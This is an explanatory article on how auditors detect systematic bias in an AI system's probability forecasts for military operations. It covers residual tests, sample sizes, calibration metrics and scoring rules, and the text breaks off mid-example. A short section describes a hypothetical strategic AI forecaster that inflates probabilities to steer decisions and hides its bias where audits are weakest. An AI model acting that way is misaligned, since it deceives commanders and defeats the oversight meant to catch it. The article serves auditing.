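# Detecting systematic bias in an AI's probabilistic forecasts from sparse outcomes

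## What a biased forecast is and how forecasts are checked

A probabilistic forecast is the probability a forecaster gives for a yes-or-no event before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services and intelligence agencies issue such forecasts, and AI systems can now produce them on almost any subject. A forecaster's probabilities may be slightly too high or too low on average. Auditors look for this bias by comparing many forecasts with what happened. This is fairly easy for rain but much harder for military operations, because there are few outcomes to check.

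Suppose an AI system tells a commander that an operation has a 62% chance of success, but the evidence available to the system supports only 57%. The commander acts only if the chance is at least 60%, perhaps because a failure would do one and a half times as much harm as a success would do good, which puts the break-even point at 60%. The commander therefore goes ahead, but would have waited if the system had reported 57%.

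The five extra points changed the decision only because the evidence fell just short of the threshold. The commander would have waited anyway if the evidence had supported 30%, and acted anyway if it had supported 80%. A five-point overstatement changes the decision when the supported probability is between 55% and 60%. If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, one case in twenty falls in that range, so the overstatement changes about 5% of decisions. But staffs tend to drop hopeless plans early and approve obvious ones quickly, so the plans that reach a commander for a hard decision may cluster near the threshold. If those plans were spread evenly between 50% and 70%, the same overstatement would change a quarter of the decisions.

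With the payoffs above, a decision flipped from waiting to acting at 57% loses an expected 7.5% of the value of one success. A commander would hardly notice that loss in a single case, but the flipped decisions all go towards action, and one system may advise many commanders.

### Terms

The 57% is the probability that an ideal forecaster would report given the same information. We call this the true probability, q, and the reported probability p. Auditors know q only in simulations and in tests they design. Elsewhere, they have to work from outcomes. Directional bias, δ, is the average of p minus q over a set of forecasts. If the system overstates every forecast by as much as it did this one, δ is +0.05, or five percentage points.

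A forecast resolves when people learn whether the event happened. Some forecasts never resolve clearly, however long people wait. For example, a forecast that an operation will succeed never resolves if the commander calls the operation off, and its outcome is unclear if officers disagree about what counted as success.

An auditor can compute a residual for each resolved forecast by subtracting the reported probability from the outcome, scored 1 or 0. A forecast of 62% has a residual of +0.38 if the operation succeeds and −0.62 if it fails. If the true probability is 57%, the residual averages −0.05. The average residual therefore estimates the directional bias with its sign reversed, and most audits of bias use it in some form.

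Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster reports and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. A calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. For example, a forecaster who knows only that 57% of operations succeed, and reports 57% for each one, is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between plans.

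### Bias, overconfidence and random error

Forecasts can miss the true probability in several ways, and only some of them produce a lean. The table shows three forecasters predicting the same three events, which have true probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%.

| Forecaster | Reports | Errors (points) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directionally biased | 35%, 55%, 75% | +5, +5, +5 | +5 |
| Overconfident | 20%, 50%, 80% | −10, 0, +10 | 0 |
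| Randomly wrong | 37%, 42%, 71% | +7, −8, +1 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster pushes its reported probabilities towards 0 and 1. Its calibration is poor, but its errors cancel, so δ is zero. The randomly wrong forecaster's errors have no pattern and would fall differently on three new events. Random error also flips decisions near a threshold, but some towards action and others towards waiting.

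Overconfidence and directional bias can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a system forecasts only operations that planners already favour, with true probabilities of success around 80%. Overconfidence then raises nearly every forecast, and the average error looks just like a directional bias. To separate the two, an auditor needs forecasts on both sides of 50%.

Before seeing the outcomes, the auditor also has to restate every question so that a higher probability favours the same course of action. A system biased towards attacking would overstate the chance that an assault succeeds and understate the chance that the enemy reinforces in time. If the auditor pools both questions as they stand, these errors cancel in the average and hide the bias.

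### Why an audit needs many outcomes

Suppose the commander acts on the 62% forecast and the operation fails. Failure had a 43% chance if the right forecast was 57%, and a 38% chance if it was 62%. These chances are so close that an auditor who began with even odds that the system was overstating by five points should raise that probability only to 53%. A success would have lowered it to 48%. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0 or 1.

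The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden shows how hard it is to judge a forecast from one outcome. According to the KUNC radio report *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, other analysts settled on 40%, and President Obama afterwards called it "a 55-45 situation". Bin Laden was there, but that outcome favours the 60% estimate over the 40% one by a factor of only 1.5, and it hardly distinguishes 60% from 55%. It therefore gave nobody involved much reason to think they had misjudged the evidence.

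More outcomes help, though slowly at first. If twenty independent operations are each given a 62% chance of success, an average of 12.4 should succeed if the forecasts are unbiased and 11.4 if they are five percentage points too high. Random variation commonly moves the count by two in either direction, so a difference of one is too small to distinguish from chance.

An auditor of those twenty forecasts might flag the system if eight or fewer operations succeed. This rule would flag an unbiased system 3.8% of the time by chance, which is the test's false-alarm rate. It would flag the system with the five-point lean 9.6% of the time. This is the test's power, the chance of flagging a forecaster who has a bias of a stated size, and it means the audit would miss the lean about nine times in ten. Flagging the system at nine or fewer successes raises the power to about 19%, but also raises the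 false-alarm rate to 9%. With so few outcomes, no cut-off gives both high power and a low false-alarm rate.

A common standard for a useful test is that it has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power and is one-sided, meaning it looks for a lean in a single direction chosen in advance. The sample sizes below follow this standard unless stated otherwise. Detecting a five-point lean under this standard requires far more than twenty forecasts.

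### Honest error and strategic bias

A system's forecasts can be biased without any intent to mislead. If the units whose reports it was trained on habitually exaggerated their successes, it may have learned success rates that are five percentage points too high. A strategic forecaster, by contrast, shifts its reports to influence decisions and takes the audit into account. It might believe an operation has a 57% chance of success but report 62% because it favours the operation.

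An auditor can detect bias by comparing a system's reported probabilities with the outcomes. But if an honestly mistaken system and a strategic one shift the same forecasts by the same amounts, no test on these data can tell them apart. The cause still matters because an honest error stays roughly where it was when auditors change their methods, and correcting the training data or the reported probabilities may remove it. A strategic forecaster can move its bias into the forecasts that auditors are least able to check, such as those close to a decision threshold or those unlikely ever to resolve.

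### What AI systems now do for military staffs

The 62% forecast is invented, but commanders already take advice from AI. The most widely reported American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September, and that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, described a bot that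 gives Transportation Command's commander a morning summary of movements and delays over the past day. Other tools come closer to advising commanders on what to do. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner that generates and compares courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that operational systems which rank courses of action for commanders fall outside the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons.

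Few of these systems are known to report numerical probabilities. The clearest case is the classifier, a program that labels what a sensor has picked up and can attach a confidence estimate to the label. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) calls such estimates "often dubious", because classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. A classifier's estimate also concerns what an object is, not whether an attack on it will succeed. Ukraine does have forecasting tools. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a model that predicts attacks by drone type, area and time window, and KP.UA's *ШІ прогнозуватиме дії ворога* ("AI will forecast the enemy's actions") covers SPECTR, a platform that Ukraine's defence ministry is testing. Such forecasts are well suited to probabilities, but it is unclear whether a staff officer sees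 a percentage, a ranking or a shaded map. Public evidence is lacking that any fielded system gives commanders a numerical chance of operational success. An Army intelligence adviser quoted in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) went further, saying that automated target recognition works but automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today".

That gap may be narrower than it looks, since any officer with access to a language model can ask it for a percentage and will usually get one, but the answer may not be kept. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the British defence ministry has no central tracking of AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. An audit cannot start without a log of who or what made each forecast. Rapid replacement of models also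 makes auditing harder. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's current strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. A model may therefore be replaced before many of its forecasts have resolved.

### How officials respond to numerical probabilities

A biased forecast does harm only if people act on it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested how 407 national security officials, most of them serving US officers, respond to probabilities expressed in words and in numbers. The officials read fictional proposals, including one for a raid to free hostages from a compound in Syria. Some were randomly assigned to read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and others that the chance was 65%. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for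 more information.

Among 199 students at Air University, a US Air Force college, who saw only the hostage case, stating probabilities as numbers lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 208 students at the National War College, who saw three kinds of proposal, the average effect on support for acting was close to zero. Neither result supports the fear, common among practitioners, that numbers would look more scientific than they are and so encourage rash action. In a second experiment, the War College group estimated probabilities themselves. Those who answered in numbers gave estimates that were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who chose from a list of words. Their accuracy was also 14% worse on the Brier score, the squared difference between probability and outcome, mostly because of the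 weakest forecasters.

The more important result for a biased adviser is that the probabilities influenced officials' judgement. Officials generally opposed the proposals when the probabilities were pessimistic and supported them when they were optimistic. The versions of the hostage case put the chance that the hostages were in the compound at 50%, 65% and 80%, so they don't show how much a five-point change would matter. The estimates also came from human analysts. Officials might give more weight to a machine's estimate, since people tend to over-rely on computer output, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list among the risks of these systems.

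Extra caution would not protect a commander from a biased forecast either. A commander who responds to numerical forecasts by requiring a probability of 65% instead of 60% will approve fewer operations, but a five-point overstatement will still cause the commander to approve operations for which the evidence supports only 60% to 65%.

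## How many resolved forecasts a calibration test needs

A calibration test on twenty forecasts would miss a systematic bias of five percentage points about nine times in ten. The number of forecasts needed for a reliable test depends mostly on the size of the bias, and less on how close the forecasts are to 50%. It also depends on the test, because some of the most popular calibration tests are poorly suited to detecting systematic bias.

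### The residual test

The simplest test adds up the residuals, written y − p, where y is the outcome. The auditor then divides the total by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

Z = Σ(y − p) / √Σp(1 − p)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of events. An event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), the variances of independent events add up, and the square root of the total is the standard deviation. If the forecasts are unbiased and there are enough of them, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Forecasts that are too high push Z below zero. An unbiased forecaster gets a Z below −1.645 5% of the time, so an auditor who suspects overstatement can use that value as the cut-off.

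The rule that flags a system when eight or fewer of twenty operations succeed is an example of this test. For twenty forecasts of 62%, the expected number of successes is 12.4, with a standard deviation of 2.17. Eight successes give a Z of −2.03, which is past the cut-off, while nine give only −1.57.

The test also works when the forecasts differ. Suppose an auditor has 100 forecasts of 60% and 100 of 80%. The expected number of successes is 140, the variance is 24 + 16 = 40, and the standard deviation is 6.3, so the auditor flags the system at 129 successes or fewer. A system whose forecasts are five points too high would average 130 successes, so the audit would catch it slightly less than half the time, even with 200 forecasts.

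*Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) traces the theory behind this test to a 1993 paper by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid. The 1993 result covers forecasts issued one after another, each of which may draw on earlier outcomes, so it applies to a system that learns as operations resolve. It also lets the auditor weight residuals differently, as long as each weight is set before the auditor sees the outcome. It doesn't cover a batch of forecasts issued together whose outcomes are positively correlated. Such a batch holds less information than its size suggests, and the sample sizes below assume independent outcomes.

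### The sample-size formula

If every forecast is too high by δ, the sum of n residuals (outcome minus forecast) averages −nδ. The standard deviation of this sum is about √(n·p(1 − p)) when the forecasts are all close to p. Z, the sum divided by its standard deviation, therefore averages about −δ√n / √(p(1 − p)).

An average of −1.645 would not be enough, because Z would then miss the cut-off half the time. For 80% power, the average has to lie a further 0.842 standard deviations beyond the cut-off, since 80% of a normal distribution lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above its mean. The total distance required is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487. Setting the average Z to that distance and solving for n gives

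n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² · p(1 − p) / δ² ≈ 6.18 · p(1 − p) / δ²

| Directional bias | Forecasts needed near 50% | Forecasts needed near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | – |
| 5 points | 618 | 220 |
| 2 points | 3,860 | 1,390 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | 5,560 |

The table has no entry for a ten-point bias near 10%, because an event overstated by that much would never happen.

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many forecasts, because δ is squared. For the system that reports 62% when the evidence supports 57%, the formula gives about 580 forecasts. A staff that resolved one of these a week would need eleven years. The formula also gives the smallest bias that an audit of a given size can reliably detect, which is about 12 points with 100 forecasts near 50% and 28 points with 20.

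The formula is approximate because it assumes the same random variation for biased and unbiased forecasters, which is accurate near 50% but less so near 10%. With the difference included, detecting a five-point bias near 10% takes about 180 forecasts if the system overstates and 250 if it understates. The formula also assumes that the auditor chose in advance which direction of bias to test for. An auditor testing for bias in either direction has to use a stricter cut-off on each side, and so needs 785 forecasts instead of 618.

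Few real systems are exactly unbiased, so with enough data the test will detect a bias too small to matter. For this reason, Lai and colleagues call perfect prediction an unrealistic benchmark and prefer confidence intervals to tests. After 618 forecasts near 50%, a 95% confidence interval for the bias extends about four percentage points either side of the estimate. An auditor can also tolerate a small bias and test for anything larger. But if the auditor tolerates a two-point bias, detecting a five-point bias takes about 1,720 forecasts, because the test has to detect a difference of only three points.

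### Bias in log-odds

The table suggests that forecasts near 10% are cheaper to audit than those near 50%, because their outcomes vary less. This is true only if the system adds the same number of points to both. A system might instead inflate the odds by a constant factor, which adds a constant c to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A small shift of this kind moves a probability by about c·p(1 − p), so the formula becomes

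n ≈ 6.18 / (c² · p(1 − p))

A shift of 0.2 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.22. Near 50%, this is a bias of five percentage points and takes 618 forecasts to detect, as before. Near 10%, the same shift moves the probability by less than two points and takes about 1,720 forecasts to detect. Near 1%, it takes about 15,600. Very small probabilities cause further problems because so few of the events happen.

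The log-odds scale also gives auditors a way to separate a lean from overconfidence. Lai and colleagues describe a regression that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958:

log-odds of q = β₁ + β₂ · log-odds of p

A calibrated forecaster has β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1. A nonzero intercept β₁ means the forecasts are systematically too high or too low, and a slope β₂ below 1 means they are too extreme. If the slope is fixed at 1, the standard test of the intercept, a score test, reduces to the residual test.

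### Why a cleverer test can't do much better

A more sophisticated analysis usually can't reduce the number of outcomes needed by much. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two hypotheses, at any given false-alarm rate, compares how probable each one makes the data. If every forecast is 62% and the suspected truth is 57%, that comparison depends only on how many operations succeeded, so the residual test, which counts successes, is already the most powerful. This is also true when the forecasts differ, if the bias is a constant shift in log-odds. If the bias is instead a constant number of percentage points, the best test gives more weight to forecasts far from 50%, but the gain is usually small. With equal numbers of 60% and 80% forecasts, it would reduce the required sample by about 4%.

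The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information each outcome carries. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is

D = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

After each outcome, the auditor should multiply the odds that the true probability is q rather than p by a factor that depends on the outcome. D is the average logarithm of that factor when q is true. With p at 62% and q at 57%, D is 0.0052, so each outcome raises the odds by about half a percent on average. When the bias δ is small, D is close to δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed.

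Information from independent outcomes adds up, and no calculation can extract more than the total. Any test of a fixed number of forecasts with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs a total of at least 0.8·log(0.8/0.05) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.95), or 1.91. For a five-point lean near 50%, where the divergence D is 0.0050 per forecast, this means at least 381 forecasts. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a tighter minimum of about 618. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same divergence caps the expected growth of the logarithm of an e-value, a measure of evidence based on betting.

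To do much better, an auditor needs information beyond these forecasts and outcomes. One test by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid weights the residuals using a second forecast of the same events. This helps if the second forecast shows where the first is likely to be wrong.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Many auditors begin with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot each bin's average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. If forecasts are too high throughout, the points lie below the diagonal, and if the forecaster is overconfident, they follow a shallower line that crosses it. The diagram shows the kind of error at a glance, but individual points are noisy. With twenty forecasts in a bin near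 50%, the observed share has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a five-point bias would be hard to see.

*Universal Inference for Testing Calibration of Mean Estimates* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2025) describes a newer version of the diagram that replaces hand-picked bins with isotonic regression. This method fits the best curve that never falls as the forecast rises, merging neighbouring forecasts whenever the higher forecast has the lower average outcome. The auditor no longer has to choose bins, but the method assumes that the system ranks the events correctly.

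Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed share in each bin, usually weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. Random gaps above and below the diagonal don't cancel when their absolute values are averaged, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a positive score. The table shows the average ECE for forecasts near 50% in ten equal bins.

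| Forecasts | Average ECE with no bias | Average ECE with a five-point lean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.3 points | 12.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |

With 100 forecasts, nearly all of the expected calibration error (ECE) is noise, and the systematic bias adds only 0.6 points. An auditor who took an ECE of 12 points at face value would wrongly conclude that an unbiased system was seriously miscalibrated. An auditor who compared one system tested on 100 forecasts with another tested on 1,000 would probably prefer the second just because it was tested on more forecasts.

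More data does not automatically remove this inflation. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that ECE has a "noise floor" if the auditor narrows the bins as data arrive, so that the number of forecasts in each stays limited. Wide bins average away more noise but can hide errors that cancel within a bin. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which a related score, based on squared gaps, is lower on average for a miscalibrated forecaster than for a calibrated one. The paper recommends subtracting the part of the score expected from chance and testing for significance before drawing conclusions. In its tests of image classifiers, one recalibrated network with an ECE of 0.62% failed a calibration test, while another with 1.13% passed.

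Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer a method without bins. The auditor sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and plots the running total of the residuals, divided by the total number of forecasts. The graph stays near zero if the forecasts are calibrated and slopes steadily downwards if they are all too high. Its final value is the average residual, which is what the residual test uses. The auditor can also test for other patterns by using the graph's largest distance from zero.

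### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which medical researchers commonly use to check predictions of risk, turns the binned comparison into a formal test. An auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Sort the forecasts and divide them into groups, usually ten of equal size.
2. Add up the forecasts in each group to get the expected number of events, and subtract this from the group's size to get the expected number of non-events.
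3. Square the difference between the observed and expected number of events and divide it by the expected number. Do the same for non-events, and add up the results from all groups.
4. Compare the total with a chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. With ten groups, a calibrated forecaster exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time.

Step 4 applies when the auditor tests forecasts on new data. If the model was fitted to the same outcomes, the cut-off is lower.

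Suppose an auditor has 1,000 forecasts, all close to 60%, in ten groups of 100. Each group should have 60 successes but has 55. Each group therefore adds 5²/60 + 5²/40 = 1.04 to the chi-squared statistic, and the total of 10.4 is well below the cut-off of 18.3. The residual test on the same data gives a Z of −3.2, and an unbiased forecaster would produce a Z that low less than once in a thousand audits. Real groups would vary more, which would usually raise the chi-squared total. Squaring discards the direction of each error, so ten shortfalls count the same as five shortfalls and five surpluses of the same size, although only the ten shortfalls suggest systematic bias.

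The choice of groups can also determine whether a test rejects calibration. Henzi and colleagues fitted a model of credit card default to the 2005 records of 12,000 customers in Taiwan, corrected its probabilities with isotonic regression on another 12,000, and tested the corrected forecasts on 6,000 more. They ran the Hosmer–Lemeshow test with 80 reasonable groupings, which combined five ways of drawing the boundaries with 5 to 20 groups. The p-value, which is the chance that a calibrated forecaster would score at least as badly, ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. It was below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting calibration, in 24 of the 80 cases.

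Some of this instability came from ties. Isotonic regression gives many customers exactly the same forecast, so the tester has to decide how to divide them among groups. All sixteen groupings that placed defaulters first among tied customers gave a p-value of 0.00. A system that reports round percentages would also produce many ties. Groups of equal width never split tied forecasts, but they still gave p-values from 0.00 to 0.77. An auditor who tried several groupings could report whichever result suited them. Before the correction, the model's errors were so large that the test rejected it with all 80 groupings, so the choice of grouping mattered only once the errors were small, as they would be with a slight bias.

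### The cost of testing for everything

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is less able to detect a lean because it also tests for many other patterns. Each of the ten groups adds random variation to the total, and the cut-off must be high enough to allow for it. The next table compares tests for the same five-point lean near 50%, using large-sample approximations.

| Test | What it can detect | Forecasts needed |
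|---|---|---|
| Residual test, one-sided | A lean in one chosen direction | 618 |
| Residual test, two-sided | A lean in either direction | 785 |
| Largest distance of the cumulative graph | A lean, or a run of errors over part of the range | 830 |
| Cox's intercept and slope together | A lean or overconfidence | 960 |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, ten groups | Any pattern across ten groups | 1,620 |

With 618 forecasts, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test would detect the lean only 33% of the time, compared with 80% for the one-sided residual test.

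More general tests need more forecasts to detect small errors. T-Cal, Lee and colleagues' test, assumes only that the error changes smoothly as the forecast rises. If the error can't change faster than some fixed rate, the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−1/2) for the residual test. Halving the detectable error then takes 5.7 times as many forecasts instead of four. Lee and colleagues proved that no test can reliably detect the error from a finite sample if the error only has to be continuous, because it may then oscillate arbitrarily fast. T-Cal also repeats the test at many bin widths and divides its 5% false-alarm rate among them. With 10,000 forecasts there are 24 widths, so each gets about 0.2%.

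This generality is useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Lee and colleagues simulated a forecaster whose errors switched rapidly between too high and too low. With 10,000 forecasts, T-Cal detected errors that Cox's test and a test based on ECE with fixed bins usually missed. The residual test would also have missed them, because the errors cancel out. A sensible audit would therefore use the residual test to decide whether to flag directional bias, and the general tests and diagrams to look for other faults.

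Some newer tests guarantee their false-alarm rate in samples of any size. They typically use part of the data to learn the pattern of error and the rest to test it. Delong and Wüthrich note that such tests have less power than classical ones. Henzi and colleagues' version reliably found slight errors only in samples of more than 2,000.

### Distance from calibration

Computer scientists have studied how much data a calibration test needs in general, and they began by replacing ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows why with an example, adapted here to military operations. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of operation, one that always fails and one that always succeeds. A system that reports 50% for both is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero. If it instead reports 49% for the first kind and 51% for the second,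 its forecasts become slightly more informative, but its ECE without bins jumps to 49 points. Equal-width bins don't solve the problem, because the result then depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both forecasts in the middle bin and gives an ECE of zero, while an even number puts a boundary between them at 50% and gives about 49 points.

Błasiok and colleagues instead propose measuring the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In the example, this is one point. The distance is at least as large as the directional bias, because a calibrated forecaster's average forecast has to match the share of events that happen. A test that can detect a distance of five points can therefore also detect a directional bias of five points.

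*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) defines a calibration test as a procedure that can tell a perfectly calibrated forecaster from one at least ε away from calibration, and do so correctly at least two-thirds of the time. When distance is measured using only forecasts and outcomes, the paper shows that a number of forecasts of order 1/ε² is both necessary and sufficient. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number needed, as it does for the residual test. Tests based on binned ECE need at least order 1/ε^2.5 forecasts. These results omit a constant multiplier, so they don't give sample sizes that can be compared with the 618.

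The full distance, which also accounts for the situation behind each forecast, is harder to measure. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), estimating it to within ε takes at least order √N/ε forecasts, where N is the number of distinct situations. But when ε is moderate, a much smaller sample, whose size doesn't grow with N, is enough to avoid overestimating it. A small audit may therefore be enough to show that a system is far from calibrated, but a low estimate would be weak evidence that the system is close to calibrated.

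A commander may care more about the harm that miscalibration does to decisions. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) measures this harm by how much a decision-maker could gain by adjusting the forecasts before acting on them. If the adjustment can be any smooth function of the forecast, no finite sample is enough to estimate the gain. Estimation becomes feasible if the adjustment never reverses the order of two forecasts. Subtracting five percentage points from every forecast meets this condition, so auditors can in principle estimate how much correcting a constant bias would help.

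### Searching for bias in subgroups

A system may be biased only on certain forecasts, such as those for one type of operation or those near the commander's threshold. Suppose it overstates one forecast in ten by five percentage points and reports the rest correctly. The average bias is then half a point, and with forecasts near 50%, the residual test needs about 61,800 of them to detect it. If the auditor correctly guesses which tenth is biased and tests only those forecasts, 618 are enough, but the auditor must collect about 6,180 forecasts in all to get them.

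An auditor who doesn't know which subgroups of forecasts might be biased has to test many of them, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing twenty separate subgroups at the 5% level would flag an unbiased system in at least one of them 64% of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of subgroups, so that each of the twenty is tested at a stricter 0.25%.

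| Subgroups searched | Cut-off for Z | Forecasts needed in the biased subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.645 | 618 |
| 10 | −2.58 | 1,170 |
| 100 | −3.29 | 1,710 |
| 1,000 | −3.89 | 2,240 |

Even with the stricter cut-off, searching 1,000 subgroups takes less than four times as many forecasts per subgroup as testing one. Dividing the forecasts into subgroups raises the total more, because each subgroup contains only a fraction of them. Ten equal, non-overlapping subgroups would need 11,700 forecasts in total, and finer divisions would need more.

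Multicalibration requires a forecaster to be calibrated in every subgroup of a large collection at once, even when the subgroups overlap or are too numerous to list. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) considers an outsider, such as a regulator, who checks a forecaster that someone else built. The number of resolved forecasts the outsider needs depends on the collection's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that its subgroups can divide in every possible way. For small ε, estimating the worst subgroup's calibration error to within ε takes at least order √d/ε² forecasts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, order (d + m)/ε² are enough, where m is the number of different probabilities that the forecaster reports. This error weights each subgroup by its size, so a five-point bias in a subgroup with a tenth of the forecasts counts as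 half a point. Okoroafor also proves that for some collections no efficient algorithm can compute the estimate, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Building a forecaster that is calibrated in every subgroup takes even more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) finds that it takes about 1/ε³ outcomes when the number of subgroups grows as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for overall calibration. With a small, fixed number of subgroups, it takes on the order of 1/ε². An auditor with few outcomes is therefore better off choosing a few subgroups in advance, starting with forecasts near decision thresholds, where bias would change the most decisions.

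## Why scoring rules find a directional bias more slowly

Forecasting tournaments and AI benchmarks usually grade forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Scores measure overall accuracy well, but detecting a small directional bias with them takes many outcomes. In the example below, an audit based on scores needs between four and a hundred times as many outcomes as the residual test.

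### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 62% scores 0.14 if the event happens and 0.38 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic (log) score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the log score is 4.6, while the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Auditors normally average either score over many forecasts.

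*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), from the US Weather Bureau, introduced the Brier score to stop forecasters from improving their scores by "playing the system", or forecasting something other than what they expected. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the modern definition. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not. A forecaster who believes an operation has a 57% chance of success expects an average distance of 0.49 from reporting 57%, but only 0.43 from reporting 100%.

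### What a small lean costs

If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the expected score of a perfect forecaster, and the second is the penalty for error. A forecaster who overstates every probability by δ therefore has an expected penalty of δ², which is 0.0025 for a bias of five percentage points and 0.01 for ten. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that this penalty is the same whatever the true probability is, and calls such penalties "almost inexistent".

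The penalty is small because the Brier score's average includes decisions that nobody has to make. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) explain in *Weighted Brier Score* that half the expected Brier score equals the expected loss from acting on the forecast, averaged evenly over every decision threshold from 0 to 100%. If a forecast p overstates the true probability q by δ, the decision changes only at thresholds between q and p, which are a fraction δ of the total. The extra loss at those thresholds averages δ/2, so the average over all thresholds is δ²/2, and doubling that gives the Brier penalty of δ². A commander whose threshold is 60% may lose much more than this average if many forecasts fall near 60%. Zhu and colleagues propose giving more weight to the thresholds that people actually use.

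Question difficulty affects the score far more than a small lean does. In Hoessly's example, a perfect forecaster's expected score rises by 0.07 when the true probability goes from 10% to 20%. That is 28 times the 0.0025 penalty for a five-point lean. If a system's average score worsened by 0.0025 from one year to the next, slightly harder questions would be enough to explain it. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations.

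Hoessly also simulated how much scores vary by chance. For one realistic distribution of patients' risks, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.168, and predictions that were ten percentage points too high had a median of 0.178. With 1,000 patients, 95% of the scores for perfect predictions fell between 0.156 and 0.181, and 95% of the scores for biased predictions fell between 0.169 and 0.188. A score of 0.175 could easily have come from either, even though the bias was twice the size of the one in the commander's example.

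### Three tests of the same forecasts

Suppose a system reports 25% for each of a series of independent events whose true probability is 20%. An auditor could look for the five-point lean in three ways:

1. **Test the residuals.** The auditor checks whether events happen less often than 25% of the time. The difference to detect is 0.05, and each outcome has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.
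2. **Compare scores with a perfect reference.** A second forecaster reports 20% for every event, and the auditor subtracts its Brier score from the system's. The result is −0.0775 if the event happens and +0.0225 if it doesn't. It averages 0.0025, with a standard deviation of 0.04.
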